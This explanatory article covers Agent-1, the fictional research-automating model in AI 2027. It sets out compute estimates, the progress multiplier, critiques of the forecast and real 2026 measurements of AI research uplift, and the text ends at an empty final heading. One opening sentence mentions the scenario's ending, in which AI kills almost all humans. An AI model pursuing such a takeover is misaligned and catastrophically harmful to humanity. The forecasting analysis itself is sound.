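# Agent-1 in AI 2027: the fictional model that begins to automate AI research

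## What Agent-1 is and what it does in the scenario

Agent-1 is a fictional AI model in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that follows AI development from mid-2025 to about 2030. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, trains Agent-1 in late 2025 and uses it for AI research. By early 2026, the company is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. This acceleration compounds and leads to the scenario's more dramatic events, including an ending in which AI kills almost all humans in 2030.

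### Origin and stated confidence

The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit that gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Five people wrote the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the organization, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. In 2021 he published a forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. Thomas Larsen is a former AI safety researcher who founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student, prepared the estimates of computing power. The blogger Scott Alexander, a part-time volunteer, rewrote the drafts in a livelier style.

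In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why the team wrote the scenario. Many people had argued that advanced AI might take over, but few had worked out how it would happen, and a concrete story gives critics something specific to dispute. The team offers it as a prediction, not a recommendation. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024. The team then worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, scrapped the result and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of the main players, and took comments from more than 100 people.

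Several research supplements accompany the story. According to Lifland, the team did much of the work on computing power early and used the numbers in the story. The supplements on timelines and on the speed of later progress came late and mainly set out reasoning the team had already used. The scenario therefore relies more on judgment for Agent-1's effect on research than for its size, which was calculated.

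At publication, the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, though they were not sure of it, as some readers have inferred from the title. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists them as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the writing began, and moving the whole story back a year would have taken a lot of work. In Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves roughly a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly.

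AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because that part mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI's own contribution to research starts to change those trends, and the scenario says the pace that year could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than it describes. Nearly all of Agent-1's story falls in the better-grounded period, so it is one of the fairer parts of the forecast to compare with real events.

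### Computing power, algorithms and weights

AI improves in two main ways. One is using more computing power, or compute, by running more chips or running them for longer. Researchers count the compute that goes into a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The other is algorithmic progress, which means finding better algorithms that get more capability out of the same compute. If the cost of training a model of a given quality halves in a year, for instance, a company can train an equally good model for half the money or a better one for the same money. Algorithmic progress includes occasional changes of approach as well as small gains in efficiency. AI 2027 estimates that it makes up about half of current AI progress.

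OpenBrain's 50% speedup applies only to algorithmic progress, and Agent-1 does not make chips arrive any sooner. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) concentrates on software because a company can apply a better algorithm to its next model almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It first adjusts them until the model predicts text well, then until it can follow instructions and carry out tasks. In the story, OpenBrain's weights fill a file of several terabytes. The company can run as many copies of Agent-1 from that file as its chips allow. A thief with the file could do the same, so the weights become a target for Chinese intelligence.

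### Agent-1's story, from late 2025 to January 2027

When the story opens in mid-2025, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, are expensive and unreliable. Coding agents have the same faults but already save programmers hours or even days on some jobs. At the end of that year, OpenBrain's leading public model is Agent-0. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals and also wants to stay ahead of DeepCent, the fictional company that leads Chinese AI in the scenario. It decides to focus on AI that can speed up AI research, since automating each part of that work should help it build the next model sooner.

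Agent-1 is good at many things and especially useful for AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to OpenBrain's deliberate focus on research skills, the company's large store of in-house code, which provides relevant training data, and the fact that computers can check much programming work automatically. The same training also makes Agent-1 a good hacker.

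OpenBrain does not release Agent-1 at first. In early 2026, several competitors' public models, including one with open weights, match or exceed Agent-0, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Its researchers continue to use successively better versions internally.

Late in 2026 OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier for customers to adapt to their own uses. By this point in the story, AI has begun to take jobs and create others. Junior software engineers struggle to find work, while people who can manage teams of AIs and check their output earn a great deal.

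By January 2027, OpenBrain is using Agent-1 to help post-train its successor, Agent-2. Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that can do useful work. OpenBrain generates large amounts of synthetic data, filters it for quality and feeds it to Agent-2. It also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, and trains Agent-2 almost continuously on games, coding problems and research problems. AI 2027 doesn't specify which of these jobs Agent-1 does. The latest version of Agent-1 could by then double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and Agent-2 can triple it.

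### How much compute Agent-1 takes

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists the training runs behind the story. The last column compares them with GPT-4, OpenAI's real 2023 model, using a figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's training.

| Fictional model | Training period | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 50 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 200 |
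| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 1,000 |

AI 2027 gives Agent-1's training compute as 4 × 10^27 FLOP in a figure beside the main text, which agrees with Dean's number. Just before introducing Agent-1, the main text mentions a larger number, 10^28 FLOP, which readers can easily mistake for Agent-1's compute. The larger number is how much compute OpenBrain's new datacenters could put into a 150-day training run once they are finished.

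Both numbers seem consistent with the same set of assumptions. The fictional datacenters hold the equivalent of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If every chip worked on a single run for 150 days at 30% of peak speed, the total would be just under 10^28 operations. For Agent-1, Dean starts from a smaller fleet, 9% of a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents, and assigns 40% of it to training. Those roughly 650,000 chips, running for eight months at the same 30%, would perform 4 × 10^27 operations. The 40% is one of the less certain inputs. Dean calls the estimates of how companies divide their compute a best guess, and has more confidence in the estimates of how many chips the world will make.

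The dates also differ slightly. In the story, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025, while in Dean's table the run ends in February 2026. The difference matters little, because OpenBrain keeps updating the model after it is in use, and AI 2027 itself calls "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer. For example, if Agent-1 is weak in an obscure programming language, the company generates practice data in that language and trains the model further.

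### An uneven set of skills

Agent-1 has learned more facts than any human, can program in practically every language, and solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly. It is bad at long tasks, even simple ones, such as beating a video game it has not played before. *AI 2027* compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", noting that a day's work can usually be split into smaller pieces, so a person who divides up the job well can still get a lot out of the model.

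In a footnote Kokotajlo and colleagues attach three predicted test scores to this description:

- **OSWorld, 80%.** This benchmark consists of basic computer tasks. The authors equate the score with the level of a skilled person who is not an expert, although in an earlier footnote they put such a person at 70%. They expected the agents of mid-2025 to reach 65%.
- **Cybench, 85%.** Here the tasks are hacking problems. The score would match a top professional team on problems that take such teams four hours.
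- **RE-Bench, 1.3.** The test covers well-defined engineering tasks in AI research, and its scores are not percentages: 1 stands for a reference solution that the designers prepared. A score of 1.3 would match top human experts who had eight hours for each task.

All three tests give the model a defined problem and score the result, so they mostly measure what Agent-1 is good at. A model could score high on RE-Bench and still be a poor researcher, because someone else has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as solving it, and those decisions are a large part of the work in a real laboratory. AI 2027 illustrates Agent-1's weakness at long tasks with the video game example but gives no score for it.

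### Assisting research and automating it

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection means coming up with ideas, deciding which ones get computing time, and interpreting the results. Implementation means writing the code for an experiment, running it and monitoring it. They expect AI to take over implementation first, because there is plenty of existing code to learn from and it is much easier to check whether a program works than whether an idea was worth pursuing.

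Suppose a team at OpenBrain suspects that a change to the training method would help. A researcher proposes the change and argues that it should take priority over other projects. The team then writes the code, tries it at very small scale to find bugs, and launches a larger run. When the run ends, the researchers decide whether the improvement is real and what to test next. Agent-1 can considerably shorten the writing and debugging, at least where a person has clearly specified what the code should do. It does little to shorten the larger run, and the researchers still choose which changes to try and judge whether they worked.

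Although the early 2026 chapter is titled "Coding Automation", automation only begins there. Full automation of coding comes in March 2027 with Agent-3, the scenario's first superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, while being much faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that the company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human researchers, with each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top human coder. Agent-1 is far from this threshold and needs careful management to get through a working day.

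Even Agent-3 does not replace the researchers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it and keeps its human engineers to help manage them. The model still lacks enough research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Taste is harder to train than coding because there is less data to learn from and research decisions take longer to show results. The story does not reach an AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher until August 2027.

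These milestones make the line between helping with research and doing it look sharper than it is. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect any superhuman coder to have some taste too, and they give a 15% chance that the first one will already match or nearly match the best researchers. AI 2027 rates Agent-2, two months before the coding milestone, as equal in taste to an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile, but gives Agent-1 no such rating. Dean's projected budgets also imply a slow start, with a leading company using about 3% of its compute to run AI for research in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. The share for experiments rises much more steeply, from 6% in 2026 to 35% by the end of 2027, because compute to test ideas becomes the scarce resource once AI supplies most of the labor.

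## What "50% faster algorithmic progress" means, and whether it is plausible

### The progress multiplier

AI 2027 gives Agent-1 a progress multiplier of 1.5. With Agent-1's help, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI, so a year's worth of research takes eight months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing two versions of the same company, one that uses AI to speed up its search for better algorithms and one that doesn't. Neither is allowed to add much compute (they suggest about 1%). If the second version needs N weeks to make the progress the first makes in one, the multiplier is N. The second version can still experiment on models and use them to generate training data, but it can't use them to come up with ideas, choose experiments or write the code.

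The comparison covers the whole research process, including the days researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish. A tool that halves coding time therefore does not give a multiplier of 2.

The multiplier is also a relative speed. It compares OpenBrain's progress in 2026 with what the same company would achieve that year without AI, so it doesn't measure whether research is faster than in 2024. If the easy discoveries are running out, a company without AI might progress at only 80% of its 2024 pace, and a multiplier of 1.5 would bring it to 120% of that pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland leave these diminishing returns out of the multiplier and account for them separately. They also assume that the company without AI has the staff OpenBrain would have had if hiring had followed past trends, because otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by firing people.

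### From faster coding to faster AI progress

Suppose Agent-1 takes ten minutes to write a script that would have taken an engineer two hours. That is a twelvefold speedup on one task. The engineer still has to plan the work and fix the AI's mistakes, so coding as a whole might go only twice as fast, which is a coding uplift of 2. The research project speeds up by less because the experiments take as long as before, and the progress multiplier measures this smaller gain.

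The AI Futures Project's timelines forecast includes a rough guess that if AI made many researchers 50% more productive, algorithmic progress might be only 15% faster, because limited compute would hold them back. At that ratio, the scenario's 50% faster algorithmic progress would require researchers to become more than twice as productive.

Overall AI progress speeds up by less again, since Agent-1 does nothing for the growth of compute. If algorithms supply a share *a* of progress and the multiplier is *m*, then:

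overall speed = *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*)

If half of progress comes from algorithms, a 1.5 multiplier on that half makes OpenBrain's AI improve 25% faster overall (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25). A gain that would have taken a year takes a little under ten months. In May 2025, Lifland raised the estimate of algorithms' share from 50% to 55%, which barely changes the result.

### The bottleneck objection

A common objection to large multipliers is that the parts of research AI can't speed up will hold back the rest. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, puts a number on this. If AI speeds up a share *p* of research time by a factor of *s* and leaves everything else alone, the whole process speeds up by:

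1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI makes half of the work in a project go three times as fast. That half now takes a sixth of the project's original time, and the other half still takes half of it. The project therefore takes two thirds as long, which is a multiplier of 1.5. Even if the AI worked instantly, it would have to handle at least a third of the research, measured by the time it originally took, to reach 1.5. It would have to handle at least four fifths to reach 5, the multiplier Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast for the superhuman coder.

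Steve Newman raises the objection to this higher figure in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*. Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, so an AI that automated 80% of their work would need a much wider range of skills than the models of 2025 had. Progress also depends on compute and data, so if AI made a company's staff five times as productive, its research would speed up by much less than five times. Newman concludes that a fivefold speedup would require AI to automate far more than 80% of the work, or to help in other ways, such as choosing better experiments.

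The objection is weaker against Agent-1, which needs to speed up roughly a third to a half of research time. Writing and debugging code could plausibly take up that much of a project with short experiments, but would take up much less of a project that spends weeks waiting for one large training run.

### How cheap coding could change research

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the speed of today's research tasks doesn't limit the whole process, because AI can also change which tasks researchers do. They imagine an AI that is extremely good at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Even if carrying them out took half of researchers' time, progress could more than double, because each experiment would teach them more. This is a fair answer to Amdahl's law in general, but it gives little support to the claims about Agent-1, since even Agent-3 lacks that kind of research taste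 in the story.

Their estimate for the superhuman coder is more relevant because it relies on faster coding rather than research taste. They suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster, then guess how a company would reorganize its research.

| Change | How it would work | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated compute | The company gives its most important team far more chips, which no longer sit idle while people write code | 1.5 to 3 |
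| Smaller experiments | Teams find ways to test ideas with less compute and favor research that needs little of it | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste | AI looks for bugs before each run, watches it and stops it once the result is clear | 1.2 to 2 |
| Richer experiments | Each experiment tests more variables or rules out more alternative explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lost diversity | Copies of the same AI share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

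Concentrating compute on the best team contributes the most to the speedup. Suppose that team normally gets 20% of the company's compute. Giving it all of the compute would provide five times as much, but the team would work only about 1.5 times faster because the chips would be mostly idle while it wrote its next experiment. If coding were nearly instant, the team could work almost five times faster.

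The factors multiply to about 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland round this down to 5 and call it "just a guess". The method may overshoot. When they extend it to the next milestone, an AI that matches the best human researchers, it gives a multiplier of 417, which they reject as too high. They also cite an earlier survey about a similar scenario, with five respondents who were current or former employees of leading AI companies. The respondents' estimates for the separate factors multiplied to about 14, but their direct estimates of the total speedup averaged about 5. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any help the superhuman coder might give with choosing experiments.

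Agent-1 could bring some of these gains early, such as catching bugs before expensive runs, which doesn't require a superhuman coder. Concentrating compute probably requires a nearly superhuman coder, because the benefit depends on coding taking almost no time. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't give a similar breakdown for the 1.5 multiplier, so it is best read as a judgment.

### Estimates for an AI like Agent-1

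Soon after the scenario came out, a reader on the forum LessWrong found Agent-1's skills believable but thought they were only a marginal improvement on existing models, and doubted that they would make research 50% faster. Another reader replied that by about April 2026, AI might handle well-defined tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours, and could then do much of the coding and help run experiments.

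Even this more sympathetic reader thought 50% was somewhat high and guessed about 25%. By Amdahl's law, AI could achieve a 25% speedup by tripling the speed of 30% of the work, rather than the half needed for 50%. The same reader objected more strongly to the scenario's estimate of a 13% speedup in April 2025 and suggested 5%. The skeptic still had some doubts about both of the scenario's figures but said they seemed "overall not implausible".

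The timelines forecast also contains a lower estimate, although Lifland co-wrote it. AI 2027 expects Agent-1 to score 1.3 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. Nikola Jurkovic, who also co-wrote the forecast, expected algorithmic progress to be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 once a public model scored 1.5, and Lifland roughly agreed. The middle of that range, on the logarithmic scale the forecasters generally used, is about 17%. Chatbots were already speeding up research by perhaps 10% in 2024, so the total speedup compared with no AI is just under 30%.

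The two forecasts aren't perfectly comparable, because OpenBrain's internal versions of Agent-1 would be better than its public models. Still, 50% looks high for an AI with Agent-1's skills, even by the AI Futures Project's own reasoning. It is near the top of the range Jurkovic gave.

### From 1.5 to 2,000

The multiplier rises throughout the scenario as the models improve. In the table below, the figures for Agent-1 and Agent-2 come from the story, and those for the later milestones come from Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. The last column applies the conversion formula, with algorithms accounting for half of AI progress.

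| Stage | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Latest version of Agent-1 | January 2027 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | 2 |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 13 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | About 126 |
| Superintelligence in every field | December 2027 | 2,000 | About 1,000 |

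Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the time between milestones by estimating how long humans would need without AI or extra compute, then shortening that estimate to account for AI's speedup. For example, they think humans would probably take about four years to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman AI researcher. Their simulation gives a median of about four months, with the multiplier rising from 5 to 25 during that time. At Agent-1's multiplier of 1.5, the same work would take two years and eight months.

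The later multipliers are based on little data. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with researchers who work 30 times faster but have no more compute. They guess that this would make progress 7 times faster, partly because six AI safety researchers had told them how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow their work. They multiply by 3 for having many more researchers and by 2.5 for making each one as good as the company's best, then cut the result by about half for lost diversity. That comes to about 26, and another survey-based method gives 24. For the superintelligent researcher, they multiply by another 10, based on what eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said about the value of research taste. These numbers affect the speed of the scenario's later events but not Agent-1's multiplier of 1.5.

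### titotal's criticism of the forecasting code

The timelines forecast also needed multipliers for the period before the superhuman coder, because faster research makes it arrive sooner. Its code set them along an exponential curve from about 1.1 in early 2025 to an estimate for the superhuman coder, for which Lifland used 8.5 rather than 5.

Lifland meant to apply the curve only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which would grow from 0.1 to 7.5. The multiplier would then be 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, measured by progress rather than by date. The code mistakenly applied the curve to the whole multiplier, giving 3.06 at the halfway point.

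The pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized the forecast at length in June 2025, and one of the objections led to the discovery of this bug. When titotal ran the curve backward, it gave multipliers below 1 for earlier years, which would mean AI had been slowing research down. That contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. The AI Futures Project acknowledged the mistake in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, having paid titotal $500 for finding it. Fixing it moved the median date for the superhuman coder back by nine months. The corrected curve roughly matched six people's estimates of how much past models had helped.

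titotal also argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with such weak theory and so little testing against data. The AI Futures Project disagreed with most of the critique. It answered that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. But the fixes added up. Together with corrections suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own, they moved the median in one version of the forecast from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

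The bug especially exaggerated the help from models like Agent-1. The multiplier reaches 1.5 after 15% of the progress needed for a superhuman coder on the faulty curve, compared with 37% on the intended one. The story's figure probably didn't come from this code, since the timelines work came late in the project. The intended curve fits the story better because early 2026 is a little less than halfway between the scenario's publication and its superhuman coder, and by then the faulty curve would probably have been well above 1.5.

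### The December 2025 revision

At the end of 2025 the team replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full automation of coding about three to five years later. With typical settings, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031. The old model gave January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how quickly the tasks AI could handle were expected to get longer.

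In the comparison with January 2027, about two of the five years come from AI speeding up research less before the superhuman coder arrives, partly because the old model overstated how much AI would help early on. The bug explains about half of that difference, and the rest comes from the intended curve, which the team now also considers too optimistic.

The other reason is diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement tends to take more work than the one before. The old model left this out. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research and kept it there, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. Suppose a company has done ten years' worth of research, and each doubling of that total brings the same gain. With a constant staff and no AI, the next gain would take ten years and the one after that twenty. A multiplier of 1.5 would cut these to about seven and thirteen years,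 but the second gain would still take twice as long as the first.

The remaining three years come in roughly equal parts from new estimates of how AI's coding skills will grow, slower expected growth in compute and staff, and a change in how the model handles experiments. The old model counted only labor as an input to algorithmic progress, while the new one also includes the compute needed to run experiments, one of the bottlenecks Newman had pointed to. Kokotajlo still expected roughly the same sequence of events as in AI 2027, perhaps taking a year or two longer.

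## How AI's real effect on research in 2026 compares with the scenario

No AI company has published a measured progress multiplier, so whether any reached Agent-1's 1.5 in 2026 can only be estimated. The available estimates suggest that the leading companies were at roughly 1.2 to 1.3 in early spring, when OpenBrain is already at 1.5 in the scenario, and that Anthropic may have reached 1.5 by the middle of the year. They are based on data such as how long programmers take to finish a task or how much code they write, and converting that data to a multiplier takes several uncertain steps.

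### Developers' time and their own estimates

The most careful experiments come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. These experiments measure how long programmers take to complete individual tasks. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

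METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before now needed 18% less time with AI than without it, so they worked about 1.2 times as fast. The 47 newcomers needed 4% less. Chance could explain both results, because the confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

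METR thinks AI's true effect was probably larger, because the experiment tended to miss the people and tasks it helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their hours. The results are therefore more useful as a rough lower limit for open-source programmers than as an estimate for AI companies.

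In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students, how much AI was helping them. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work the person produced). The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on how the question was worded. The two can differ because people take on extra work when AI makes it quick. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour, but would never have spent the several days it would take without AI. Value is closer to what the progress multiplier measures.

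Both answers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many other respondents came from its staff's networks. METR's employees, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

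### Greenblatt's estimates and the dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic got a higher number when it polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a new model it had not released to the public. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true figure was probably somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

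Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave much lower estimates in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which describes the situation at the start of April. He estimated how many times faster people would have to work without AI to be as well off as they are with it. For engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, he put this at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year, and he expected it to be considerably lower at Google DeepMind. Greenblatt argues that people tend to ask instead how long their current work would take without AI, which could give an answer anywhere from 3 to 20 times as long. He considers this a worse measure, since people have chosen much of that work because AI is good at it.

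Greenblatt estimated that AI multiplied the pace of overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2, with algorithms accounting for perhaps 60% to 80% of that progress. On that basis, his overall figures convert to a progress multiplier of between 1.19 and 1.33. These are an outsider's best guesses with little supporting argument, but they are for nearly the same quantity and date as the scenario's 1.5.

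In the report released with Mythos Preview, called a system card, Anthropic included its survey and argued that doubling its overall pace of progress would require an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed. If the observed uplift was the survey's 4x, Anthropic would need about 40x. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that about 5x would be enough.

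The calculation starts with researcher uplift, which is how many times faster all of a company's technical staff would have to work, in everything from coding to meetings, to do as well without AI. Greenblatt combines it with the compute available for experiments:

speed of algorithmic progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If both inputs double, algorithmic progress doubles, but an uplift of 4 with no extra compute makes it only about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt assumes here that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress, so an uplift of 4 would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would require algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 5.3. He estimates that the AI Futures Project's model would require an uplift of about 8.

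Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor. He also accepts that Anthropic may have meant 40 on the scale of its survey, which he thinks mostly captured impressions. If he came to believe that the real uplift was 4, his median date for Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. Automated Coder is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

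With compute held equal, the second term of the same formula drops out, and Agent-1's multiplier of 1.5 would require a researcher uplift of about 2.1. In April, Greenblatt estimated the uplift at 1.55, which gives a multiplier of 1.27. A private estimate of 1.7, which the AI Futures Project used in its August forecasts, gives 1.34.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it counts lines regardless of their quality. Human review of the code has also become a bottleneck.

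In July, METR's Thomas Kwa used the figure to estimate researcher uplift. Kwa treats research as a product of two inputs, code and everything else, using a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa then assumes that AI helps only with code, so the amount of other work stays the same. Dividing output with AI by output without it cancels the other work and leaves:

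researcher uplift = *M*^*β*

*M* is the increase in code. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 for *β* because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. With *β* = 0.3, the uplift falls to about 1.9.

The result depends much less on how easily code can replace other research work. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers should spend less time coding. In one version of Kwa's calculation they spend only 17% of their time on it, so AI must make each hour of coding 23 times as productive to explain the eightfold increase. If code is a good substitute for other work, they should spend more time coding, and at 83% of their time a 4.8-fold speedup is enough. The overall uplift barely changes, at 2.75 in one case and 2.91 in the other. This is partly a mathematical coincidence,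 because the two effects nearly cancel when output rises by a factor close to 7.4.

Kwa has larger worries about the code itself. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, more than code that an expensive training run depends on. Adjusting for this lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's experiment of early 2025, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves 4.4, which lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Some of the new code may be barely useful, and people may write more of it than their research needs because working with agents is fun.

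On the other hand, the calculation counts only AI's effect on coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic has some evidence that AI can help with other work. It asked Claude models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

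Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to the main estimates. The last column shows how much the result changes when labor's exponent varies from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Estimate (2026) | Researcher uplift | Implied progress multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt of Redwood Research, April | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
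| METR survey, value of work | 1.4 to 2 | 1.2 to 1.46 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Kwa, adjusted for longer code | 1.84 to 2.08 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| Kwa, central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Anthropic staff survey, taken literally | 4 | 2.14 | 1.5 to 2.6 |

The METR row assumes that AI companies' researchers gain as much as the survey's mostly outside respondents. Kwa's central estimate would put Anthropic above Agent-1's multiplier of 1.5 in the second quarter, a few months later than OpenBrain. Under that estimate, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had come nowhere near doubling its pace. A modest correction for longer code would lower the multiplier to 1.5 or just below.

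### OpenAI's figures for agents

OpenAI has published more recent data, but they are harder to convert. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI calculated agent-workdays by adding up the time all its agents spent running and dividing by eight hours.

This measures an input to research. If a researcher sets six agents to work on a problem for four hours and throws away everything except one agent's results, the total still rises by three workdays. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Researchers were running a record number of experiments, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, and that growth doesn't count toward a multiplier. OpenAI said the overall pace of research was unlikely to keep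 up with these numbers. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, also cautioned against reading the 3.1 as 3.1 times the scientific output.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents completed tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate also varied by the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

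These are success rates on tasks that researchers chose to give to AI, and OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. The rates leave out the work people kept for themselves, the time they spent checking results, and how much each task contributed to a better algorithm.

One question in the November survey comes closer to measuring a multiplier. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of compute slows algorithmic progress by about 15%, so agents worth that much compute would imply a multiplier of about 1.17. The headcount answer implies at most 1.32, because losing 40% of the staff generally hurts less than having everyone work 40% slower. Both estimates are well below the scenario's 1.5, but they are rough because the question was hypothetical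 and researchers may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none.

### How the authors grade the scenario

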